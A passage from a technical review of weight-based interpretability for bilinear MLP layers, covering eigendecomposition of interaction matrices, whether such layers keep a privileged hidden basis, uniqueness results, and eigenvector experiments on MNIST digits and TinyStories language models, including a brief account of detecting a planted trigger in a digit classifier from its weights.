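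Sharkey starts from a set of features and doesn't explain how to find them. He also assumes that researchers can make sense of very large linear maps. He acknowledges this assumption and argues that without it, mechanistic interpretability would fail even for large linear regressions. But a table of feature pairs grows much faster than a list of features. With 2,048 input features, there are about 2.1 million distinct pairs for each output direction. Whether anyone can read such a table depends on how many of its entries are large.

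### Three analyses of the weight tensor

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* develops three methods from these ideas. The method to use depends on whether a researcher already has features for both the layer's input and output, for its output only, or for neither.

If SAEs have already supplied features on both sides of the layer, the researcher can calculate the interaction dᵢᵀQdⱼ between any pair of input features for any output feature. Here u is the direction that the output SAE uses to detect the output feature. In the six-layer model that Pearce and colleagues studied in most detail, each SAE had 2,048 features, of which 30 were active at a time. At most 465 of the 2.1 million possible pairs can therefore contribute to a given output feature on any one token.

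However, the method takes over any errors in the SAEs. If the input SAE rebuilds x as x̂ and leaves an error r, so that x = x̂ + r, then

xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQr + rᵀQr.

The table of feature pairs covers only the first term. Although the layer's formula is exact, an explanation in terms of SAE features omits whatever the SAE doesn't capture.

**Eigendecomposition for a chosen output.** Often a researcher knows which output to explain but not which inputs matter. The output direction may be the one that the model uses to score a token or an image class, the difference between two such directions, or a feature that a later layer uses. Since Q is symmetric, it splits into

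Q = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + …,

where the eigenvectors e are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each eigenvalue λ is an ordinary real number. The output along u becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ….

No cross terms remain, so each eigenvector contributes separately to the output, raising it if its eigenvalue is positive and lowering it if the eigenvalue is negative.

A layer with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let the units compute x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, and let the down-projection add them to one output with weights 1, 1 and 4. The output is

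x₁² + x₂² + 4x₁x₂.

The two squares go on the diagonal of Q, and symmetrisation splits the 4 equally between the two off-diagonal entries:

Q = [[1, 2], [2, 1]].

Its eigenvalues solve (1 − λ)² − 4 = 0, so they are 3 and −1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Substituting them gives

output = 3 · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 1 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)².

Both formulas give the same results:

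| Input | From the hidden units | From the eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1.5 · 4 − 0.5 · 0 = 6 |
| (1, −1) | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | 1.5 · 0 − 0.5 · 4 = −2 |

The second formula is easier to interpret because it shows that inputs that agree raise the output and inputs that oppose each other lower it. The units x₁² and x₂² are 1 for both inputs in the table, so examining either unit would not reveal this pattern. The second formula also has two terms in place of the three units.

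An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because e and −e give the same (e·x)². If e has both positive and negative entries, an input that matches only the positive entries or only the negative ones produces a large value, but an input that matches both produces a small one. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the example, (x₁ − x₂)² equals XOR if x₁ and x₂ can each be only 0 or 1, since it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

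The eigenvalues also help a researcher choose which eigenvectors to drop. Keeping the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with k terms. However, this approximation treats all input directions alike, and a direction with a large eigenvalue matters little if real text rarely produces it. Sharkey raised a similar concern about singular vectors, since a layer's largest outputs depend on its inputs as well as its weights. A researcher can instead rank eigenvectors by their average contribution on real data, but then the ranking no longer comes from the weights alone.

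When no features are available, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition to find candidate output directions from the tensor itself. They flatten each output coordinate's interaction matrix into a row and stack the rows into a matrix, with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each pair of inputs. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which splits this matrix into components ranked by size. Each component has an output direction, a size, and an interaction matrix that they can split into eigenvectors as before. Sharkey had suggested this kind of decomposition in 2023.

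For a layer with Llama's dimensions, Tarasov and colleagues warn that this analysis involves the full 69 billion entries. There is a cheaper way to find the leading output directions, using only the overlaps between the weights of different hidden units. For units a and b, the overlap between their symmetric matrices is

½[(wₐ·w_b)(vₐ·v_b) + (wₐ·v_b)(vₐ·w_b)].

With 14,336 hidden units this requires about 206 million numbers, which is large but manageable. Deciding what the directions mean is harder. Tarasov and colleagues stress that the general family of decompositions that includes this one has no unique answer, so one shouldn't read meaning directly into the vectors it returns. The simpler version that Pearce and colleagues use does give a unique answer, apart from signs, when no two components have the same size. But it requires all the output directions to be perpendicular, and the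 features in a trained network need not be perpendicular.

### What an exact description guarantees

*Weight-based Decomposition* presents exactness as an advantage over SAEs, because the eigenvectors reproduce the layer's computation without an unexplained error term. The layer's output along u equals xᵀQx for every possible input, including text unlike anything in a test set, whereas testing a circuit on 40 sentences shows only how it behaves on sentences of that kind.

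Exactness also lets researchers bound the error from simplifying. If they drop every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most ε in size, the output along u changes by at most ε|x|², where |x| is the length of the input vector. Dropping the second term in the worked example leaves 1.5(x₁ + x₂)². At (1, −1) this gives 0 instead of −2. The error of 2 equals the bound, because the dropped eigenvalue is −1, so ε = 1, and |x|² = 2. Pearce and colleagues hope that such guarantees could support safety claims about a layer. The bound can be loose in practice. If the input has 512 coordinates with an average square of 1, dropping eigenvalues of only 0.01 could change the output by about 5 in the worst case.

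The guarantee covers one layer. It doesn't cover how earlier layers produced x or what later layers do with the result, and extending it through a deep network is much harder.

Exactness also doesn't make the description understandable. The original formula, P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), is already exact, but nobody regards printing the three matrices as an explanation. Even a random symmetric matrix has an exact eigendecomposition. With an input of 4,096 coordinates, the complete decomposition for one output direction can have 4,096 eigenvectors with 4,096 entries each, which is no shorter than Q. It is shorter only when a few terms are enough, and dropping the rest makes it inexact. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether trained layers have a few dominant eigenvectors that people can recognise, which only experiments can show.

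Some of the researchers behind bilinear layers accept this point. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by its complexity and by how much information is needed to correct its errors. An exact rewriting needs no corrections, but it may still be complex. They warn that a mathematically simpler description can have parts that are harder for people to understand, and that it is then an improvement only if the simplification outweighs the added difficulty. They conjecture that simpler descriptions will usually be easier to understand, because a capable model's important regularities are mostly ones that people can grasp. If this is false for some model, they note, compressing that model's description will not make it understandable.

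There can also be more than one exact description. The output in the worked example equals 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)², but it also equals (x₁ + 2x₂)² − 3x₂². Both versions have one positive and one negative term, as every two-term version must, but they use different input directions. Eigendecomposition gives the first version because its directions are perpendicular.

Because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, the decomposition can hide meaningful features. Suppose a layer's output is (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)², where d₁ and d₂ are two meaningful features of length 1 that are not perpendicular, with d₁·d₂ = 0.5. The eigenvectors then lie along d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The decomposition is exact, but it returns neither feature. Superposition makes such cases likely, because features in superposition can't all be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge the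 problem and suggest looking for sparse, non-perpendicular components in the weight tensor instead.

Finally, the model never calculates an eigenvector's contribution on the way to its output. In the example, the layer computes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, but never (x₁ + x₂)². Gauderis and colleagues distinguish an explanation that only gives the right outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. The interaction matrix meets the stricter standard at the edges of the layer, where its input and output are the same as the layer's, but only the hidden units meet it inside the layer. Gauderis and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, because they see no guarantee that an architecture's own divisions line up with meaningful steps. Hidden units still have a practical advantage for someone who wants to intervene on a running model, because changing one eigenvector's contribution means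 calculating it separately and adjusting the layer's output to match.

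## Does a bilinear layer really lose its hidden basis?

A bilinear layer multiplies its two projections one unit at a time, and this step depends on the choice of axes, as an activation function does. Yet both sides tend to assume that removing the activation function leaves the hidden layer without a privileged basis, although they disagree about whether this is a loss.

### Rotating before and after the product

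Write a = Wx and b = Vx for the two projections, so that a ⊙ b holds the values of the hidden units. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating a and b before multiplying them would give the same result as rotating their product. Two hidden units with a = b = (1, 0), and a rotation of 45 degrees, are enough to check this:

| Order | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then rotate | (1, 0) ⊙ (1, 0) = (1, 0), which rotates to | (0.71, 0.71) |
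| Rotate, then multiply | (0.71, 0.71) ⊙ (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The results differ, as they did for ReLU. The hidden axes of a bilinear layer are therefore privileged in the architectural sense.

One can still do the multiplication in rotated coordinates, but only with a different rule. If a and b now stand for the rotated projections, the two coordinates of the rotated product are

0.71(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) and 0.71(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂).

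After the rotation, each coordinate depends on both entries of a and both entries of b, whereas along the original axes each unit depends only on its own entry of a and its own entry of b. Sharkey's formula for the layer includes a three-way array that is 1 where all three indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. This array records the hidden axes, and rotating it puts non-zero entries where there were zeros.

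The only changes of axes that preserve entry-by-entry multiplication are reordering and rescaling the units. Two vectors along different axes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiply to (0, 0). After a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which multiply to (−0.5, 0.5). To keep every such product at zero, each old axis must map to its own new axis. ReLU allows the same changes, but only with positive scaling factors. A bilinear layer also allows negative factors, because the down-projection can absorb the sign, and it allows swapping a unit's rows of W and V.

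Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), who favour bilinear models, acknowledge in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the entry-by-entry product removes the freedom to change the hidden axes. The formal framework in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* deals with functions that act on one number at a time, so it doesn't cover the product, which takes two.

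Rotating a bilinear layer's hidden values after the product, and reversing the rotation in the down-projection, leaves the outputs unchanged, but the same is true of every MLP, including one with ReLU. Bilinear layers are special because a linear combination of their hidden units still has an interaction matrix. However, a single unit usually couldn't compute that combination. With two inputs, for example, a single unit (w·x)(v·x) is zero along a whole line, whereas x₁² + x₂², the sum of two units, is zero only at the origin.

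### One function, two sets of units

Although the axes matter to the computation, a researcher who knows only what the layer computes may be unable to tell what its units are. Suppose a layer has two inputs and these two outputs:

y₁ = x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = x₁² − x₂².

Layer A has the units x₁² and x₂², which it combines into the outputs y₁ = x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = x₁² − x₂². Layer B has the units x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Its second unit equals y₂, and twice its first unit minus its second equals y₁. The two layers give the same outputs for every input, but their second units are different functions.

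This matters for anyone who studies a layer by removing units. The table shows what happens when a researcher sets the second unit to zero:

| Input | Intact outputs, both layers | Layer A without its second unit | Layer B without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

For the input (1, 0), the second unit is irrelevant in layer A and important in layer B. For (1, 1), the reverse is true. A circuit of hidden units therefore describes how one layer produces its outputs, and another layer with identical outputs can have a different circuit. The interaction matrices for y₁ and y₂ are the same in both layers.

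A ReLU layer's output usually reveals more about its units than a bilinear layer's does. Each ReLU unit creates a crease in the output where the unit switches on, so one can often locate the units by finding the creases. A bilinear layer's output is smooth everywhere, so its units can't be located this way.

Counting parameters explains why the example has more than one solution. A unit with two inputs and two outputs has six weights, two of which only set the relative scale of its three vectors. That leaves four free parameters per unit, or eight for the layer, but two quadratic functions of two inputs together have only six coefficients. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) generalizes this argument. If the terms of a decomposition have more free parameters than the tensor has entries, the decomposition has infinitely many forms.

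### When the function determines the units

The two-output example is far smaller than any real layer, and in larger layers the ambiguity can disappear. The ambiguity depends on which weighted sums of units could themselves be single units. In the example, αx₁² + βx₂² factors into a product of two linear projections whenever α and β have opposite signs, so there are infinitely many candidates for the second unit.

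Now suppose a bilinear layer has four inputs and two hidden units, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and outputs their sum and difference. The mixture αx₁x₂ + βx₃x₄ is a product of two linear projections only if α or β is zero, so no pair of units can produce these outputs except x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ or rescaled copies of them.

Mathematicians have studied this question because it also arises when engineers separate mixed signals. They write a three-way array as a sum of terms, each combining a vector with a matrix of limited rank. A bilinear unit is such a term. Its vector is its column of the down-projection, and its matrix, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), has rank 2 unless w and v are parallel.

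*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) restates a theorem that gives a simple sufficient condition for uniqueness. The units are unique, up to the harmless changes described above, if no two of them have parallel columns in the down-projection and all the rows of W and V together are linearly independent. One can then recover the units from the weight tensor by calculating eigenvalues. The four-input example meets this condition, but the two-input example can't, because its two units have four rows in a two-dimensional space.

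The condition is too strict for language models. A layer with 4,096 inputs can have independent rows only if it has at most 2,048 units, but Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units per layer. Domanov and De Lathauwer restate a second theorem that raises the limit to 4,094 units for typical weights, but this is still too low.

*Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) goes much further. It proves bounds for a large class of decompositions and combines them with an earlier theorem on uniqueness. For a bilinear layer with d inputs and d outputs, the bounds imply that, for typical weights, the layer's outputs determine its units as long as there are fewer than about d²/6 of them, when d is large. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the limit is about 2.8 million units, nearly 200 times as many as Llama has. A bilinear layer of Llama's size is so far below the limit because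 its units have about 176 million free parameters, while its outputs have about 34 billion distinct coefficients.

Identifying the hidden units requires the whole weight tensor. A single interaction matrix doesn't determine them, because a quadratic function can usually be written as a sum of products in many ways. A researcher who studies one output direction at a time therefore discards the information needed to identify the units.

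"Typical" means that the exceptions have zero probability for weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Trained weights aren't drawn this way, and two kinds of exception are easy to describe.

The first arises when several units have the same column p in the down-projection. Together they contribute p times the sum of their values, and that sum is the dot product of their parts of a and b. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. In the rotation test, for example, the entries of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both add up to 1. Rotating the group's rows of W and V together therefore doesn't change the layer's output, so the group has no privileged basis. This isn't true of a group of ReLU units with the same column.

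The other exception is a group of units that share a row of W. Together they contribute the common factor w·x times an ordinary linear layer, whose hidden axes are arbitrary. Trained layers could contain groups close to either case, but no one appears to have published measurements of how common they are.

Uniqueness also has limited practical value. The theorem rules out any other set of the same number of units that computes exactly the same function, but another set could approximate it very closely. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the units. Most importantly, it doesn't show that they are meaningful. A layer with random weights is the clearest case in which the function determines the units, and nobody expects those units to represent anything.

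### Whether training aligns features with the units

The rotation test shows that the architecture gives the hidden axes a special role, but it doesn't show how strongly the product encourages features to align with them. There are arguments on both sides of that question.

The main reason to expect weaker encouragement for features to align with the hidden basis is that a bilinear unit has no off state, so it only partly filters out interference from other features. If interference adds 0.1 to each projection when both should be zero, the unit's value is just 0.01. But if one projection is correctly 1, an error of 0.1 in the other changes the unit's value by 0.1.

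Still, multiplication pushes values towards zero. If the two projections behave like independent standard normal variables, their product is within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a single projection. A ReLU unit that took one of these projections as input would output exactly zero half the time. By this measure, a bilinear unit falls between a linear unit and a ReLU unit.

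The product can also favor concentrating a signal in one unit. If a and b both have length 1 and lie along the same hidden axis, their product has length 1. If both are spread evenly over 14,336 units, their product has a length of only 0.008. When the units' down-projection columns point in unrelated directions, the spread-out version needs much larger down-projection weights to have the same effect. When the columns are identical, the small values add up to 1 and concentration has no advantage. Any pressure to align with the hidden axes therefore depends on how the units write to the residual stream.

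Training may favour one set of units even where the function doesn't determine them. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, rescaling a unit's vectors w, v and p to the same length minimises it without changing what the unit computes, and the unit's penalty is then 3(|w||v||p|)^(2/3). The total is about 7.6 for layer A and 10.8 for layer B, so weight decay favours layer A although the two layers compute the same function. Pearce and colleagues trained their models with weight decay, but their optimiser applies it slightly differently, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Small weights also need not make a unit understandable.

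Direct evidence comes from other kinds of layer. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* describes an experiment that replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLPs with one that makes the hidden units compete. In randomised, blinded tests, people could then match a substantially larger share of units to a recognisable concept, with little or no loss in performance. The activation function can therefore substantially affect how well hidden units align with concepts. But the experiment compared two activation functions, so it doesn't show how much alignment remains when a product replaces the activation function, as in a bilinear layer.

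The rotation experiments by Brown and colleagues would be easy to adapt. In a bilinear layer, one would rotate both projections before the product, then freeze the layer and retrain the later ones as before. With two units and a 45-degree rotation, the hidden values become

½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) and ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂).

Their sum is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, so the down-projection can still recover the total of the original units, but not a₁b₁ or a₂b₂ separately. Rotation should therefore do lasting damage here too, unless later layers can do the task another way. In the image classifiers that Brown and colleagues tested, the damage was greater in later layers, and the first few layers were relatively resistant.

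Such a result would confirm that the axes matter to the network, but the units could still be polysemantic. *Soft Matching Distance* instead compares separately trained networks to test whether they converge on similar axes or learn similar spaces with arbitrary axes. For ResNet20 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the match between networks was best along the original axes and declined gradually as the researchers rotated the axes. The same test on pairs of bilinear models would show whether training returns to similar units.

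A poor match would be hard to interpret, because it might mean only that the two runs had learned different functions. Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by giving two networks the same frozen early layers and training the rest separately, which made the units of the later layers match much better. Freezing two blocks was enough to improve the match significantly in both ConvNeXt and vision transformer models. A bilinear experiment could do the same, so that both runs at least start from the same input features.

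Tests based on the distribution of activations need an untrained layer as a baseline, to separate the effects of training from those of multiplication. High kurtosis was a sign of special axes in the residual stream, but the product of two independent normal variables already has a kurtosis of 9, against 3 for a normal variable. An untrained bilinear layer would therefore show heavy tails along its hidden axes, and a random rotation that mixes thousands of units would largely remove them. Bird's method, which looks for activations that cluster around particular directions, could have a similar problem. The comparison between circuits of original and rotated units needs the same baseline, since it could favour the original units simply because a few of them have very large values.

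Nobody appears to have published such a test on a bilinear language model, so it remains unknown whether a bilinear layer's features align with its hidden units. Architecturally, the layer does have a privileged hidden basis. The claim that it has none holds only in the sense that researchers can describe exactly what the layer computes without referring to its hidden axes. Two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised weight tensors are equal, even if their hidden units differ.

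Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this fact to compare networks. They trained an image classifier with one bilinear layer to read house numbers, then trained it further to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. This backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. They then tested how clearly different methods separated versions of the model saved before the change from those saved after it, scoring each method by the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. Comparing outputs on normal images scored 0.09, and comparing the weight matrices directly scored 0.15. Comparing the weight tensors scored 0.24, or 0.43 when they looked only at the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this required knowing about the diamond in advance. The tensor comparison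 required no images and no knowledge of the diamond, and reordering the hidden units between versions would not have changed its scores.

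## Are the components found in the weights understandable?

Pearce and colleagues tested whether trained bilinear layers in image classifiers and small language models have a few dominant eigenvectors, and whether people can tell what those eigenvectors respond to. The image results are more convincing because a person can look at an eigenvector as a picture.

### Handwritten digits

The image classifiers consist of a linear embedding, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer that scores each class. Most of the experiments use MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The output layer already has a direction for each digit, so the researchers needed no SAE. They calculated the interaction matrix for each digit, found its eigenvectors and used the embedding weights to turn each eigenvector into an image.

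Only a few eigenvectors mattered much for accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used a model with 300 coordinates, which allows up to 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only the ten with the largest eigenvalues reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and the drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more.

The leading eigenvectors often look like a whole digit or a part of one. Pearce and colleagues found in their longer study that, for the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the eigenvectors detect particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

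Negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but an explanation is incomplete without them. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors contributed about equally to the scores for 5, 6 and 8. The model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

Separate training runs also lead to similar eigenvectors. Across five runs, the top eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction), and the similarity was higher for larger models. The earlier paper reports about 0.9 for roughly the first five eigenvectors per digit, but only 0.5 to 0.6 between a model and one a tenth as wide. This is better agreement than Brown and colleagues found for hidden units, but the comparison favours eigenvectors because the task fixes the ten output directions and a digit's interaction matrix doesn't depend on how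 a model arranges its hidden units.

How clear the pictures are depends on how the researchers trained the model. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors were speckled and had large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely active. Pearce and colleagues removed the edge values by adding random noise to the input of every layer during training, which also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the pictures cleaner still but returned accuracy to its original level. Two bilinear models can be equally accurate while one is much easier to read, so the architecture alone doesn't make the weights understandable.

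The longer study is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. According to its main text, noise reduces the number, but measurements in an appendix show that noise increases it, while weight decay reduces it. The measurements are better evidence, and they suggest a trade-off in which noise produces cleaner pictures but more of them.

The patterns in the eigenvectors also affect the model's answers. Pearce and colleagues used them to construct masks, faint images added to the digits to cause a chosen mistake. Without running the model, they designed each mask to activate one leading eigenvector but not the others. The masks reduced accuracy more than copies with shuffled pixels did. In a model trained without noise, even a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images caused the chosen mistake. The researchers could therefore use the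 weights to find a real weakness in the model, its edge patterns.

### Recovering a hidden rule

Another experiment used a task with a known answer, Stephen Casper's public challenge to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. Earlier solvers needed the dataset, a hint and several methods.

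Pearce and colleagues could not analyse the original network because it was not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" output directions and found one large positive eigenvalue. The positive areas of its eigenvector matched the target, and the negative areas matched the reversed version. This eigenvector was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect overfitting, and they disappeared with more regularisation.

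This is a clear success, but the rule suits the method unusually well. An eigenvector's contribution is a squared similarity, which is large for both a picture and its reverse, so one eigenvector and a threshold are almost enough to express the rule. The researchers also knew what to look for. The experiment shows that the decomposition can recover a rule of this form, but most rules a network learns won't match a single eigenvector this closely.

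### Predicting "swim"

Language models are harder to interpret because nobody can tell what a direction in the residual stream means by looking at its numbers. Pearce and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In a model this shallow, the tokens themselves can serve as input and output features.

Some parts of the weights were easy to read this way. The researchers listed the pairs of tokens that most strongly predict a quotation mark. In each pair, one token is the current one and the other reaches the MLP through a particular attention head. Of the top 100 pairs, 99 consisted of a speech verb and a comma or colon, as in "said," before a line of dialogue.

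They then looked for eigenvectors for the word "swim". The first ones they found captured grammatical patterns that would suit almost any verb, so they subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "eat". Most of the eigenvectors for the resulting direction seemed to have one meaning. One responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative eigenvector responded to water that nobody swims in, such as rain and puddles.

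The top positive eigenvector was polysemantic. It responded to phrases such as "love to", which can precede "swim", and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins the word "swimsuit". The top negative eigenvector reduced the score of "swim" when the text already contained words about swimming. The researchers suggest that it cancels a cruder prediction made elsewhere in the model.

They call these results preliminary, and two of their choices limit what the results show. They had to change the output direction before the eigenvectors became informative. They also interpreted each eigenvector by reading the text that activated it most, so although they computed the eigenvectors from the weights alone, they still needed data to interpret them, as is the case for hidden units and SAE features.

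### A circuit for "not good"

The most detailed language example comes from a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues chose two output features from an SAE on the fourth layer. Both are active on negations such as "not" and "never", but one raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe", while the other raises the scores of words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

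For the first of these features, labelled "not-good", the largest interactions are between features for negation and features that would otherwise predict negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, but together they switch the prediction from negative words to positive ones.

The interaction matrix for this feature has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If p and q are the input's components along the two eigenvectors, their combined contribution is

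0.62p² − 0.66q².

As a simplified example of how this works as an AND, suppose that a sentiment feature adds 1 to both p and q, while a negation feature adds 1 to p and subtracts 1 from q.

| Active features | p | q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Negation | 1 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2.48 |

The formula also factors approximately into (0.79p + 0.81q)(0.79p − 0.81q), a product of two linear projections, which is what a single bilinear hidden unit computes. One unit could therefore compute most of what this circuit computes, although the researchers didn't check whether any of the layer's 2,048 units does. If one does, the example would support studying hidden units as much as studying eigenvectors.

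The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but not how often it finds such circuits.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

In a broader test, Pearce and colleagues approximated many SAE features by their leading eigenvectors. They used the same TinyStories model and two models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The FineWeb models had 12 and 16 layers, with 162 million and 335 million parameters respectively. In each model, they studied a layer about two thirds of the way through.

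On tokens where a feature was active, its largest eigenvector alone gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75. A complete decomposition has hundreds of eigenvectors, so these results suggest that the cherry-picked circuit is not unusual in having only a few important directions.

But a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. The researchers also left out tokens where the feature was inactive. Correlations were generally lower on those tokens, which they attribute to noise dominating there. An approximation could therefore do well on this test and still produce many false positives. The test shows that the explanation of a feature can be short, which is necessary for understanding it but not enough, because people may still be unable to interpret the eigenvectors.

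### Where the output directions come from

Every result so far depends on a direction that the researchers supplied. For digits and single words, they can take it from the model's last layer. The middle of a deep model has no such ready-made directions, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they then rely on SAEs trained on data. This weakens one of the main claims in *Weight-based Decomposition*, that eigenvectors avoid the data dependence of SAEs, because the calculation uses only the weights once a direction has been chosen.

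One of their experiments shows how much the choice matters. They trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated the features of each SAE with two eigenvectors. In the table, "performance recovered" is the share of the performance lost by deleting the layer's output that returns when the SAE's reconstruction is used in its place.

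| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Performance recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled while the reconstruction error barely changed. All five SAEs describe the same layer, so the layer's weights can't explain the difference. Someone who had stopped training the SAE early would have seen a similar reconstruction error and concluded that the layer's features were too complicated for a few eigenvectors to describe.

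Pearce and colleagues interpret the change as a hidden transition that occurs as the SAE converges. If so, the layer may compute some outputs from only a few input directions, and longer training brings the SAE's features closer to those outputs. Researchers could then use the weights to check an SAE, because features that need many eigenvectors may be poorly trained.

The early failures may have occurred because some features stayed close to their random starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained dictionaries on a layer of Gemma 3 4B and, like Pearce and colleagues, kept only the most active features. Many features barely moved from their starting directions during training. An arbitrary output direction mixes the contributions of all the hidden units, so there is no reason to expect a few eigenvectors to describe it. This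 would fit the results of Pearce and colleagues, whose briefly trained SAEs had some features with high correlations and others with very low ones. But they didn't measure how far their features had moved.

Other studies confirm that good reconstruction doesn't ensure stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 25 million tokens gave reconstruction close to that of the large-data version, but only 17% of the features closely matched that version's features. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

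Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The SAEs in each pair shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't show that a feature is the only correct one. Two researchers could analyse the same bilinear layer with equally good SAEs and start from mostly different output directions.

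### Replies to the basis problem

The differences between SAEs may matter less than they appear to. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Individual unstable features vary between runs, but they lie within subspaces that recur. The features from different runs often seem to be different axes for the same subspace.

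A bilinear layer suits this situation well because the interaction matrix for a sum of output directions is the sum of their interaction matrices. If two SAEs find different axes for the same subspace, researchers can convert one set of matrices into the other exactly. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) call the same property of their quadratic dictionaries "basis independence".

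Dooms and colleagues use this property to question whether there is a true set of features to find. They compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual components agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which description is most interpretable among those that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

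This reply shows that a change of output basis loses no information, but researchers still need a way to decide which direction to study. The eigenvectors for a mixture of two directions are generally not mixtures of the eigenvectors for each, so different choices can lead to different explanations. These explanations are consistent with each other because the decompositions are exact, but they may not be equally clear. Researchers therefore don't need a privileged hidden basis, but they now have to choose a basis for the layer's output.

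Choosing the direction is easy when a researcher wants to explain a particular prediction, because the last layer supplies it. It is hardest when the researcher wants to find out what a middle layer computes but doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Pearce and colleagues' method for finding output directions from the weight tensor could help with such exploration, but the only published test discussed here is on MNIST. The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. The second tracked the orientation of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and they didn't find the results much more interpretable than those from the ten digit directions. They expect the method to be more useful with more output classes, but also to need more computation.

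### Eigenvectors with several meanings

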